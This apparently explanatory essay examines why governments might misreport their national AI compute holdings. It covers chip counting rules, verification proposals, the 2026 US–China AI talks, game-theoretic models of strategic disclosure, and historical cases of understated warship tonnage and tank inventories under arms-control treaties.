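# Why states understate or inflate their declared AI compute

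## What a declaration of national AI compute contains

AI compute is the processing capacity of chips suited to training and running AI models. A declaration of national AI compute is a state's official report of how much of that capacity it holds. The state may publish the report, give it to another government or file it with an international body. No agreement yet obliges states to exchange such declarations, but researchers who study how an AI treaty might work often discuss them, because chips are physical objects that only a handful of companies can make well, and so are easier to track than algorithms, which anyone can copy.

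A government that declares its compute may gain by misreporting it. Reporting too little could keep it under a treaty limit or help it avoid scrutiny from the foreign official who decides which chips it may buy. Reporting too much could deter a rival or attract investors. Before asking which incentive is stronger, we need to know what the figure includes, and working that out is much less straightforward than counting chips.

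### Chips, speeds and units

Training a model means adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit its training data. Running the model means using those weights to compute an answer to a user's request. Both consist almost entirely of multiplication and addition, in quantities too large for an ordinary processor to get through quickly. An accelerator is a chip built for AI that does thousands of these calculations at once. The H100, which the American company Nvidia launched in 2022, became the usual standard for comparison. Huawei's Ascend 910C is a Chinese counterpart.

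FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) is the number of arithmetic operations a chip does per second. One H100 can do about 989 trillion per second with 16-bit numbers, a common choice for training. National totals need a bigger unit, the EFLOPS, a billion billion operations per second. Roughly a thousand H100s make one EFLOPS.

FLOP is a total number of operations, such as the number used in a training run. FLOP/s measures the speed of a cluster of chips in operations per second. FLOP relates to FLOP/s as kilometres relate to kilometres per hour.

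States hold old and new chips from different makers, so analysts often convert them all to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total peak speed. Nvidia's older A100 peaks at 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, about 0.32 of an H100, so a million A100s count as about 315,000 H100-equivalents. The unit has the same flaws as peak speed. For example, Nvidia's H200 counts as one H100 because their peak speeds are the same, even though the H200 has much more memory, which lets it run large models faster. This matters particularly for China, because the H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can get under a US licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

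### Compute owned and compute used

A state can declare the compute it owns: so many chips of such a type, in such data centres. Or it can declare the compute it uses, meaning which training runs and other workloads occupied those chips, and for how long. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat these as separate problems. To establish what a state owns, they would have it report its chips, and then have inspectors visit the data centres, count what is there and install cameras to make sure the chips stay put. To establish what it does with them, they describe "compute accounting". The data centre keeps a registry of its chips' activities, outsiders test the registry, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden training run. (A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour.)

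A treaty partner who worries about training runs would want the registry as well as the chip count, because even an accurate count doesn't show how the chips are used. A million H100s working at 40% of their 16-bit peak perform about 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations, which this cluster could perform in about seven hours. In ninety days it could perform about 3 × 10²⁷. The owner might use that to train one very large model, to train three hundred models that each just reach the EU's threshold, or to answer chatbot queries without training anything.

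A record of how the compute is used would settle the matter, but it would also reveal far more. A competitor can work out how large the next model will be from the size and length of a training run, and guess when it will arrive. The competitor can also learn how efficient the lab's methods are by comparing the compute used with the finished model's abilities. A large block of chip-hours with no commercial customer suggests military or intelligence work.

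Checking such a record is even more intrusive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues from the research organisation RAND, says this requires confirming both that the declared uses are what the state claims and that there are no undeclared ones. Much of the work is identifying which models, data and code the chips ran. AI companies guard this information, so the paper considers only methods that could keep it confidential. One option is to re-run part of a declared workload in a data centre that both sides trust, though Scher and Thiergart concede that such a data centre would be hard to establish.

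A chip count is a sensitive disclosure, because a rival could use its list of data centres and addresses to choose targets. A government could still plausibly give a rival its chip count, but it seems much less likely to hand over its workload logs. The logs are also incomplete if the chip count is, because undeclared chips can do work that is never logged.

### The counting rules

A counting rule fixes which chips count, at what numerical precision, where, when and for whom. Precision makes the largest difference.

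Computers store each number in a fixed quantity of bits. Sixty-four bits give about sixteen significant digits, and people who simulate weather or nuclear explosions need most of them. AI models put up with much rougher numbers. Sixteen bits give about three digits and eight bits barely one, and many models work well enough that way. Shorter numbers need less circuitry, so the same chip gets through more of them per second. The table gives the total for a million H100s, using Nvidia's specifications for the SXM version, the fastest of the original H100 line. (A trillion operations per second times a million chips is one EFLOPS, so each figure is also the speed of a single chip in trillions.)

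| Type of calculation | A million H100s, in EFLOPS | Relative to 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit, general-purpose circuits | 34 | 0.03 |
| 64-bit, matrix circuits | 67 | 0.07 |
| 16-bit | 989 | 1 |
| 16-bit with sparsity | 1,979 | 2 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 2 |
| 8-bit with sparsity | 3,958 | 4 |

Counting sparsity doubles a country's declared compute without adding a chip. If engineers first prune a model so that two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, Nvidia's hardware can skip the multiplications by zero. Nvidia then counts the skipped operations as though the chip had done them. Few large training runs meet this condition, but the headline 16-bit and 8-bit figures in Nvidia's H100 data sheet assume it, with the caveat in a footnote. A clerk who copies those figures in good faith will report twice what the chips can ordinarily do. The figure 1,979 also appears twice, so a ministry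 that announced only "1,979 EFLOPS" could mean 8-bit speed without sparsity or 16-bit speed with it.

Even a declaration of "a million H100s" leaves the total computing power somewhat uncertain, because Nvidia also sells the H100 as a card for ordinary server slots. That version is about a quarter slower at 16 bits, at 756 trillion operations per second.

A declared total in H100-equivalents still depends on the numerical precision used to compare chips. At 16-bit precision, an A100 counts as 0.32 of an H100. The A100 has no 8-bit floating-point mode, so a rule that compares chips at 8-bit might use the A100's 16-bit speed instead, and it would then count as only 0.16. This would roughly halve the declared total of a country with mostly A100s.

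All of these are peak speeds, which a chip reaches only if it never has to wait for data from memory or from other chips. Real chips do have to wait. When Meta trained the largest of its Llama 3 models in 2024, on up to 16,000 H100s, it got 38 to 43% of the 16-bit peak. At that rate the million chips would sustain about 375 to 425 EFLOPS instead of 989. Sustained speed is the more relevant measure, but it depends on the software, the network and the job, and a state that wants a low figure can run a badly written test. Peak speed is easier to check because an inspector can look it up.

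A declaration must also specify which chips count as present. Chips may be in crates, in finished halls that have no grid connection yet, or in racks that the operator has switched off. A rule that counts installed chips includes the switched-off racks. Counting only operating chips makes the total depend on the day, and it creates a loophole because chips can be switched off for the count and back on afterwards.

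Location complicates a declaration because a chip can be in one country and used by a company from another. Chinese companies, for example, have rented computing power in data centres abroad, and AsiaOne reported that the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on the chips in such centres in mid-November 2026. If the host country counts everything on its soil and the renter's country counts everything its companies use, the same chip appears in two declarations, but if each leaves it to the other, neither declares it. A rule could assign compute by territory, ownership or use, and the choice would change the totals most for the countries that host or rent the most.

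A government knows what its own laboratories run, but private companies hold much of the country's other compute. A ministry can declare those chips only if a law requires the companies to report them. "National compute" may therefore mean either the state's own machines or everything inside the country's borders.

A declaration also needs a definition of an AI chip and a minimum size below which sites are exempt. Scher and Thiergart point out that US export controls already define AI chips. They are more worried about the size threshold, because engineers can spread a training run over several sites, and a state that wants to hide one could link clusters of, say, 5,000 chips each. If sites with fewer than 5,000 chips were exempt, a state with 200 sites of 4,900 chips each could hold 980,000 chips and declare none. Baker and colleagues focus only on uses of thousands of chips over several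 months, which spares small users the intrusion, but they still want assurance that nobody has secretly built up a large total of chips across scattered sites.

A declared total depends on which chips a state counts and the numerical precision at which it rates them, and the effects of these choices multiply. For example, a state's government laboratories might run 100,000 H100s, while its companies run 600,000 at home and rent 200,000 abroad, and another 100,000 sit in a warehouse. Counting only the government's chips, at 64 bits, gives 6.7 EFLOPS. Counting every chip, at 8 bits with sparsity, gives 3,958 EFLOPS. A more sensible rule, which counts only chips operating at home, at 16 bits without sparsity, gives 692 EFLOPS. The highest figure is about 590 times the lowest, though each is accurate under its own counting rule.

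### False numbers, misleading numbers and silence

Given agreed counting rules, a state understates its AI compute when it declares less than it holds under those rules, and inflates it when it declares more.

Suppose the rule requires a state to declare the total 16-bit peak speed, without sparsity, of every chip that it or its companies own or rent, wherever the chip is. The imaginary state should then declare 989 EFLOPS. If it declares 700, inspectors can show that the number is false by counting the chips, and the government will have to account for the difference.

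Suppose instead that there is no agreed rule on which numerical precision to report, and the state announces 67 EFLOPS with a footnote saying the figure is for 64-bit precision. The figure is true, but a reader who misses the footnote will think the country has a fifteenth of its real capacity for AI work. Counting chips doesn't expose this because none are missing, so only a rule that specifies the precision would help.

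A state can also decline to declare its compute, or one category of it such as military clusters. This avoids the risk of being caught in a lie, but outsiders will still make estimates from chip sales, power supplies and satellite photographs. If their estimates are too high, the state has to put up with them or start disclosing.

A ministry that has never surveyed the country's private data centres can publish a wrong total in good faith. A foreign analyst will have trouble telling this mistake from deceit.

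### Who reads a declaration

Rival states read a compute total as a measure of strength, and their defence planners will want to know how much of it could be used for military purposes. Treaty partners compare it with the treaty's limit. Officials who run export controls (the laws that restrict the sale, transfer or remote use of advanced chips) look for signs that their rules are working or being evaded. Investors want to know whether a country is a serious place to build an AI company. Voters and legislators at home may ask what their subsidies bought.

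A published figure reaches every reader at once. If a state declares its compute confidentially, it can give different readers different figures, though they may compare what they were told.

The same government can read a declaration in several roles. In one week of November 2026, the United States held a summit with China that touched on AI risks and tightened the rules on Chinese access to chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said on television that China was ordering few H200s, was trying to build its own line of chips and was probably many years behind, AsiaOne reported. Washington would read any compute total from Beijing as a partner, a rival and a licensor of chip exports, and it is hard to see how one number could suit all three roles.

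### The US–China talks as of December 2026

Declarations by the United States and China would matter most, and the two governments now talk about AI. In September 2026 they held the first AI dialogue under their mechanism for economic and trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, they agreed to establish a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. China's official list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes both items and a commitment to a further exchange in November, but does not mention exchanging compute figures.

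The American account is no broader. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, noted that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and otherwise describes the same two arrangements, without defining an incident. She also quoted Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, insisting that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Given that concern, he is unlikely to welcome an inventory of national compute.

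Bessent gave details of the American agenda on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command, and to set up the direct line for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These topics concern models and how people handle them. Neither side had said publicly who would staff the line or what would trigger an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Even if the line worked, a government could use it to report a problem with a model without revealing how many chips it owns.

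The Shenzhen summit on 19 November didn't change this. Afterward, Bessent described an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. AsiaOne's report of his remarks mentions restricting chips but not declaring them.

No public account of the dialogue or the channel mentions an exchange of compute figures. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggested that cooperation might begin with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, EconoTimes reported. A coarse national total might qualify, though Chan did not go that far. Two obstacles are apparent from Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. First, the governments still have to work out how the dialogue relates to export controls on AI chips, and a Chinese official can hardly discuss chip totals with Washington until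 they do. Second, the two sides may send different kinds of people. At an earlier meeting in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. Two such teams could easily agree that compute matters, but would find it harder to agree on technical details such as how to account for sparsity.

For now, anyone studying how states report their compute has to rely on what governments publish voluntarily, including China's official totals, and on outside estimates. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but the issues left over from Shenzhen are mostly tariffs.

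## How incentives turn into a wrong number

Suppose that states have agreed on counting rules and that a government knows exactly how much AI compute it holds under them. It still has to choose a number to declare. A higher number may help it with some readers and hurt it with others, and a false one may be discovered. A simple model shows how these pressures produce an error of a particular size and direction. The model is original and its numbers are made up, but its main elements come from published work on lying and disclosure.

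### A model of the declared total

Let x be the state's true holding and d its declaration, both in millions of H100-equivalents. Each million it declares brings a benefit v, perhaps because rivals become more cautious, and a cost c, perhaps because export-control officials become stricter. An error costs the state (k/2)(d − x)². Its payoff is therefore

vd − cd − (k/2)(d − x)²

Declaring slightly more changes the first two terms by v − c and the cost of the error by k(d − x). The state does best where the two are equal, which gives

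d* = x + (v − c)/k

A state inflates its declared compute if v is larger than c and understates it if c is larger than v. For example, if a state holds 1 million H100-equivalents, with v = 3, c = 5 and k = 10, it declares 0.8 million. If k is 40 instead, it declares 0.95 million.

k depends on both the chance of exposure and the size of the penalty. Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance of discovering an error, and the penalty if they do is 50 times the square of the error. The expected penalty is then 5(d − x)², so k is 10. If the chance of discovery rises to 40%, k rises to 40. The missing compute falls from 200,000 H100-equivalents to 50,000, and the state's net gain from lying falls from 0.2 to 0.05.

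Squaring the error means that doubling the size of a lie quadruples the expected penalty. This seems reasonable, since a ministry can blame a small discrepancy on a clerical error but will struggle to explain a missing fifth of the country's compute. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, gives a similar justification, which is that the expected penalty has this shape if the chance of detection is fixed and the penalty if caught rises faster than the size of the lie.

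It also means the first few missing chips carry almost no penalty, so a state with any net incentive to lie will lie at least a little. That may be too cynical, because exposure could embarrass the state however small the lie. If the expected penalty from that embarrassment were above 0.2, the state with k = 10 would do better to tell the truth.

The error in the formula doesn't depend on x. With k = 10, a state that holds 5 million chips would declare 4.8 million, or 4% too little, while a state that holds 0.25 million would declare 0.05 million, or 80% too little. If the penalty depended on the percentage error instead, large holders would misreport by a larger percentage, because each percentage point would hide more chips.

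### What a limit does to the numbers

Now add a limit L and a fixed penalty P for declaring more than L. To isolate the effect of the limit, let v equal c, so that the state would otherwise tell the truth. A state within the limit still does. A state above it can declare x honestly and pay P, or declare exactly L and pay for the error. (Declaring something in between would cost it both.) It chooses L if (k/2)(x − L)² is less than P, which means that its excess is small enough:

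x − L < √(2P/k)

With a limit of 1 million, P = 0.2 and k = 10, the right-hand side is 0.2 million.

| True holding (millions) | Cost of declaring the truth | Cost of declaring 1.0 | Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | either |
| 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 1.3 |

If a hundred states had holdings spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 million, about twenty would declare exactly 1 million, and none would declare between 1 and 1.2 million. An analyst could see that cluster and the gap above it without visiting a data centre. Raising k to 40 would halve the gap, leaving about ten states in the cluster.

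The cluster alone doesn't prove that anyone lied, because states that really stopped building when they reached the limit would also declare exactly 1 million. The analyst would need independent estimates to tell these states from those that lied. Two countries that declare one total each give the analyst far too little data to find such a pattern. It would be easier to find in reports on hundreds of individual data centres, with the reporting threshold acting as the limit.

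In the model, a state 10% over the limit lies while one 30% over confesses, because the cost of lying keeps growing with the size of the lie. If that cost had a ceiling below P, every state above the limit would declare exactly L. Real treaty violations don't fit either version neatly, and their history is a better guide to what large violators do.

If v and c differ, the limit affects different states. With v = 3, c = 5 and k = 10, a state declares 0.2 million less than it holds even without the limit, so one that holds 1.15 million declares 0.95 million and doesn't need to adjust. States that hold between 1.2 and 1.4 million declare exactly 1 million.

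### Why readers doubt a number that costs nothing

So far, v and c have depended on the declared number, whether or not anyone believes it. This fits a treaty that applies its limit to declared totals. But a state trying to deter rivals or attract investment gains only if readers believe the number.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states with something to hide cannot just talk to each other. War is wasteful, he reasoned, so two rational governments should prefer some bargain to fighting. Suppose they dispute $100 and a war would cost each of them $20. If both are certain of winning, each expects $80 from a war, and no division of $100 gives both of them that much. They could resolve their disagreement about who would win by sharing what they know about their own strength. Fearon argued that they often don't because each has private information and a reason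 to misrepresent it.

A state may exaggerate its capabilities to deter challenges or win concessions. It may also conceal them if revealing them would make it more vulnerable or spoil a surprise attack. In the model's notation, reasons to exaggerate raise v and reasons to conceal raise c.

Fearon then considered a state that can announce its position, at no cost, before a rival decides how much to demand. If the rival demanded less after a tough announcement, every state would make one, even those that would never fight. The rival would therefore learn nothing and make the same demand whatever it heard. An announcement can carry information if it is costly to make. His examples include building weapons and mobilising troops.

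Fearon's two main explanations are private information and states' inability to commit to keeping a bargain. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post that applies his paper to superintelligence, puts more weight on the second. An accurate compute declaration would do little to solve the commitment problem, because a rival that knows how many chips a state has today still cannot be sure what the state will do with them next year.

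Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the reader cannot verify it. Fearon's announcement is uninformative because every state wants to look as tough as possible, but cheap talk can be informative when the two sides' interests partly overlap. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) showed that in such cases the sender reveals only the range in which the truth lies in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected part of the proof and confirmed that the theorem holds.

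A range can be credible when an exact figure is not. Suppose readers know that a state holds between zero and 10 million H100-equivalents and think every amount is equally likely. Readers want an accurate estimate, but the state wants their estimate to be 1 million too high. If readers believed exact figures, a state with 3 million would claim 4 million, so readers shouldn't believe exact figures.

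Readers can believe a declaration of "less than 3 million" or "more than 3 million". They estimate 1.5 million, the middle of the range, when they hear the first, and 6.5 million when they hear the second. A state that holds exactly 3 million wants them to estimate 4 million, which is equally far from both estimates. States with less prefer the lower estimate and states with more prefer the higher one, so each has a reason to name the correct range.

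If the state wants the estimate to be only half a million too high, it can credibly say which of three ranges its total falls in, with boundaries at about 1.3 and 4.7 million. If it wants the estimate to be at least 2.5 million too high, no claim it makes is informative. For a state that wants to look smaller, the ranges are mirrored, so the boundary in the first example moves from 3 million to 7 million. Two governments with broadly similar interests could therefore learn something from an unverified compute total, especially a coarse one, but governments that see each other mainly as rivals should expect to learn very little.

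### When silence is bad news

In cheap-talk models, a state can say anything. At the opposite extreme, it cannot lie but may leave things out, perhaps because inspectors will later check what it says. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains this case with a box of apples. Buyers can see that the box holds at most 100 apples, and the seller knows the exact number. If he says nothing, they assume the box is empty, because with three apples he could have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", they assume exactly six, because with seven he would have said so. Since buyers assume the worst that fits his statement, he might as well tell them everything.

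Economists call this unravelling. The seller with the fullest box discloses how full it is first. Buyers then think worse of the sellers who stay silent, so the seller with the next fullest box discloses too, and so on down to the seller with nothing to show.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but cannot falsify them. The buyer treats whatever is missing as very unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything relevant. Milgrom assumed that communication is free and that the buyer can tell when something is missing. He also studied the case where the buyer can take in only a few of the data. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the weakest one reported. A ministry that wants its country to look strong, and has room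 for one figure in a press release, would similarly choose 8-bit speed with sparsity.

The apple argument applies almost unchanged to a state that wants to look strong. Such a state can prove that it has at least 500,000 H100s by letting inspectors count them. If it refuses to show any, readers can reasonably suspect that it has few.

A state that wants to look weak has a harder task, because it would need to prove that it has at most 500,000 chips. Inspectors who count 500,000 at one site learn nothing about other sites. Without some way to rule out hidden chips, a state that truthfully declares a small stock cannot distinguish itself from one with a large stock, so the unravelling never starts.

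Readers may also be unsure whether the government has anything to disclose. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller tests a product and announces only good results. Because the test is occasionally inconclusive, buyers cannot be sure that silence means a bad result, so they mark the product down less than they should. A government that says nothing about private data centres benefits from the same doubt, because readers cannot tell whether it has surveyed them.

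Silence is even harder to interpret when readers don't know whether a government wants to overstate or understate its compute. It might withhold its total because the number is embarrassingly low or because it is alarmingly high. Assuming the worst works only if readers know whether a low or a high total would be worse.

### When lying has a price

Most declarations would fall between these extremes, since a state could lie but would run some risk. In Kartik's model of this middle ground, the sender wants to look higher on some scale than he is, and a lie is worse for him the further it is from the truth, perhaps because of audits, the work of falsifying records, or a dislike of lying.

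Kartik found that almost everyone exaggerates, but readers expect this and correct for it, so they are not systematically fooled. If a sender told the truth, readers would correct his number too and conclude that he had less than he does. He therefore exaggerates, even though lying burdens him and gains him nothing.

The earlier example shows how much a penalty for lying helps readers. The state holds between zero and 10 million H100-equivalents and wants readers' estimate to be 1 million too high. Suppose a false claim hurts the state as much as an equally large gap between the readers' estimate and the one it wants. Under Kartik's formulas, a state with less than about 8.6 million declares a different number for each amount it could hold, usually close to 1 million too high. Readers can therefore work out exactly how much it holds. With cheap talk, they could tell only whether it held more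 or less than 3 million.

States with more than about 8.6 million all declare 10 million. They have to exaggerate to stand out from the states below them, but they can't credibly declare more than 10 million because everyone knows that no state has more than that. Similarly, if states want to look smaller, small holders all declare zero because they can't declare less.

Declarations approach the truth as the penalty for lying grows, and more states make the most extreme claim as it becomes small. Most of the exaggerations in the example are close to the sender's bias divided by the penalty for lying, which has the same form as (v − c)/k in the simpler model.

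### Why the direction of the bias matters so much

Readers can correct for a known bias with simple arithmetic. If a state declares 0.8 million chips and readers know that v = 3, c = 5 and k = 10, they can add back 0.2 million to get the true figure of 1 million. The same method works for a state that hides half a million chips, as long as readers know it always hides that many.

Accounting researchers have studied this closely, because company managers also report numbers they would like to improve. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 6* models a manager who can inflate reported earnings at a cost that rises with the square of the amount added. Investors subtract the amount they expect him to add, and he still adds it because they would subtract it even if he stopped.

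A small bias can mislead readers more than a large known one if they don't know its direction. Suppose they think a state is equally likely to add 0.2 million to its true total or to hide 0.2 million. If it declares 0.8 million, it could hold either 0.6 million or 1 million. If both are equally plausible, readers' best estimate is 0.8 million, which is certain to be wrong by 0.2 million.

The accounting researchers Fischer and Verrecchia formalised this in a 2000 paper. In their model, a manager may want to raise or lower the share price, and investors don't know which or how strongly. *Reporting Bias* (Nguyen, 2015) summarises the result as a slope: how much investors' estimate rises when the reported figure rises by one. Applied to a compute declaration, the slope is 1 if readers know the state's motive exactly and the state knows its own total. If the penalty for misreporting, readers'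 initial uncertainty about the total and their uncertainty about the motive are all 1 in the model's units, the slope is 0.68. If uncertainty about the motive rises to 10, the slope falls to 0.39, which means the declaration has lost most of its influence on readers, even if it is accurate.

Under the same model, a state might welcome inspections if readers know the direction of its bias. Readers then undo the effect of misreporting, so the state gains nothing from the trouble of lying and would be better off if it could bind itself to an honest count. If its motive is uncertain enough, readers can no longer correct for the bias properly, and the state gains on average from being able to misreport. It then has reason to resist inspections and to keep its motives obscure.

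Outsiders can usually guess that a company wants its profits to look high. A government's motive for misreporting its compute seems harder to guess, because the government may want its chip total to look high to a rival's generals and low to the officials who license its imports.

### One figure for two audiences

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) studies a sender who writes to two readers, either privately or in public. Suppose a state holds either many chips or few. Whichever is true, it wants its rival to believe "many" and a foreign licensing official to believe "few". The made-up numbers below show how much the state gains or loses when each reader believes the truth instead of the opposite.

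| Who believes the truth | State holds many chips | State holds few chips |
|---|---|---|
| The rival | +3 | −1 |
| The licensing official | −1 | +3 |
| Both, from one public statement | +2 | +2 |

The state has no credibility when it reports privately to either the rival or the official, because it would overstate its chips to the rival if it had few and understate them to the official if it had many. When it makes one public declaration to both, it tells the truth, because either lie would hurt it more with one audience than it would help with the other. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

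Opposing pressures keep the public declaration honest in this example only because the stakes depend on what the state holds. The state cares most about convincing the rival when it is strong and most about convincing the official when it is weak. If it always gained 3 from convincing the rival that it was strong, and always lost 1 from convincing the official of the same thing, it would declare "many" whatever it held.

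A second audience can also make a state less honest with the first. A state might tell a treaty partner the truth in confidence but exaggerate in public because investors are listening. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion, and mention that publicity could reduce statements at summit meetings to posturing. They proved that a sender who would be honest with each audience in private would also be honest with both in public, but that a sender who would be honest in public would not necessarily be honest with each in private.

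Their paper also gives a reason to disclose nothing. A boss can promote one of two employees, each of whom will stay as long as she thinks she has a fair chance. If he reveals his choice, the other employee leaves, so he keeps quiet. A government might likewise avoid declaring its compute if uncertainty keeps its rival cautious and the licensing official lenient.

These results apply when readers respond to what they believe. Farrell and Gibbons point out that tax is different, because a company's bill depends directly on the profit it reports. Many American firms in the inflationary 1970s were slow to adopt an accounting method that would have lowered their reported profits and hence their tax. One explanation is that they wanted investors to see high profits. A treaty that applies its limit to declared compute would work like the tax bill. Other governments might know that a declaration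 was 200,000 chips short, but unless they could prove it, the state would still have met the limit.

### Where the model is weakest

The model treats a state as one decision-maker who knows x. Fearon made a similar simplification, noting that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate name for his subject and that conflicts of interest between leaders and their populations are very important in practice.

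Both companies and the government could distort a national compute total before it is published. Suppose that companies hold 1 million H100-equivalents but report 1.1 million to the ministry because they hope for subsidies. The ministry believes them, subtracts 0.2 million to reassure a foreign government, and publishes 0.9 million. Foreign analysts who understand the ministry's motive but not the companies' add back 0.2 million and get 1.1 million, the same wrong total that the ministry believes.

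The people who gain from a false number may not be the people harmed if it is exposed. A minister who expects to leave office before inspectors arrive faces a low k, even if exposure would be disastrous for the country, while a civil servant who has to sign the declaration may face a high one.

The other serious weakness is that k may differ between overstatement and understatement. An inspector can test an inflated total by asking to see the chips, but testing a total that is too low requires finding undeclared chips, possibly in an undeclared building. This is the difference between proving "at least" and proving "at most" in the apple example, and it suggests that inspections make inflation riskier than understatement.

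Suppose k is 40 for inflation and 10 for understatement. A state with v − c = 2 inflates its declaration by 0.05 million, while a state with v − c = −2 understates it by 0.2 million. Readers who think the two incentives are equally likely should expect declarations to be 0.075 million too low on average, even though the incentives are equally strong.

Hiding chips from a treaty partner might lead to sanctions, while claiming chips that don't exist might lead only to ridicule. A large enough difference in penalties could make inflating the total less risky than understating it, even though inspectors can detect inflation more easily by asking to see the chips. Without inspections, nobody can ask to see them, and a government can inflate its total in a press release at very little risk.

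## Understating to stay within a treaty limit

A treaty limit gives a state its most obvious reason to understate its compute. Suppose a treaty caps each member at 1 million H100-equivalents and one of them holds 1.2 million. If it declares honestly, it has to scrap 200,000 working chips, worth $6 billion at $30,000 each. If it declares 1 million, it scraps nothing, as long as nobody finds the rest. A threshold that triggers duties has a similar effect. If only clusters above a certain size have to be inspected, an operator just above that size can avoid inspection by leaving a few chips out of its declaration.

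The earlier model attached a fixed penalty to any declaration over the limit, so it predicted that states far over the limit would admit to the excess. A duty to scrap the excess changes this, because a state that admits to more chips must scrap more. If scrapping costs a state 4 per million chips and k is 10, a state up to 0.4 million over the limit declares exactly the limit, while a state 0.6 million over admits to an excess of only 0.2 million. Governments have both falsely claimed to comply and admitted to only part of their excess.

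### Warships heavier than declared

The naval treaties between the world wars limited ships by "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea with its crew, ammunition and stores but without fuel. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped battleships at 35,000 tons each and cruisers at 10,000. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 also limited each country's total cruiser tonnage. Each government reported the displacement of its own ships, and no inspectors weighed them. Foreign observers could only estimate a ship's displacement from its length, its width and how deep it sat in the water.

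Japan had already used up its London allowance for cruisers with large guns, but it could still replace old light cruisers with about 51,000 tons of new ships by the end of 1936. The navy planned four ships of the Mogami class at 8,500 tons each and two more at 8,450, for a total of 50,900. The designers' figure for Mogami was about 9,500 tons, and at that weight only five ships would have fit within the allowance.

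The gap then grew unintentionally. The navy wanted fifteen guns and very high speed on a small hull, so the builders saved weight with light, welded structures. Firing trials and a typhoon in 1935 damaged the hulls, and repairs and strengthening brought the ships to about 11,200 tons. The original design accounted for roughly 1,000 tons of the final gap, and the work to make the ships seaworthy added the other 1,700.

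British naval architects doubted Japan's published figures. According to a story naval historians often repeat, the Royal Navy's head of ship design concluded that the Japanese were either lying or building with cardboard. But these doubts didn't lead to a better estimate. Western reference books still gave 8,500 tons during the war, and the Allies got the real weights from Japanese records and engineers after 1945.

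Germany's battleship Bismarck exceeded the 35,000-ton limit on individual ships, which Germany had accepted through its naval agreements with Britain in 1935 and 1937. Germany declared the ship at exactly 35,000 tons. Its admirals wanted 15-inch guns and heavy armour, which didn't fit within that limit, and they kept the declared figure unchanged as the ship got heavier.

| Ship | Declared, in tons | Actual, in tons | Excess over declaration |
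|---|---|---|---|
| Mogami (Japan, 1935) | 8,500 | about 11,200 after strengthening | 32% |
| Bismarck (Germany, 1940) | 35,000 | 41,000 to 42,000 | 17 to 20% |

The British Admiralty largely believed the displacement Germany declared for the Bismarck. Germany had also understated how deep the ship sat in the water, and some British planners took the reported shallow draft as a sign that it was meant to fight the Soviet Union in the Baltic. They accepted the larger displacement figure only after the Royal Navy sank the ship in May 1941 and could question survivors.

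In June 1938 Britain, the United States and France raised the battleship limit to 45,000 tons, which Bismarck would have met. Germany still didn't correct the declaration it had falsified because of the old limit, because by then a correction would have exposed two years of false statements.

Other navies took the limits seriously enough to build below them. The American cruiser Pensacola was about 900 tons under its 10,000-ton limit, and Britain's Nelson was more than 1,000 tons under its 35,000-ton limit. A cap gives every treaty member the same reason to understate, but whether a member does so depends on what it expects to happen if it is caught. Japan and Germany were both preparing to leave the treaty system, so they had less reason to worry about being caught.

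### Soviet tanks and the day of the count

Twenty-two NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in Paris on 19 November 1990. It limited tanks, artillery, armoured combat vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, and each state had to destroy or convert whatever it held there above its ceilings. The treaty also required members to exchange detailed inventories, which they planned to inspect. Douglas MacEachin, the CIA's chief of arms control intelligence, explained the incentive to understate at a hearing recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* (1991): states had to declare everything in the zone on the day of signature, because that determined what they had to destroy.

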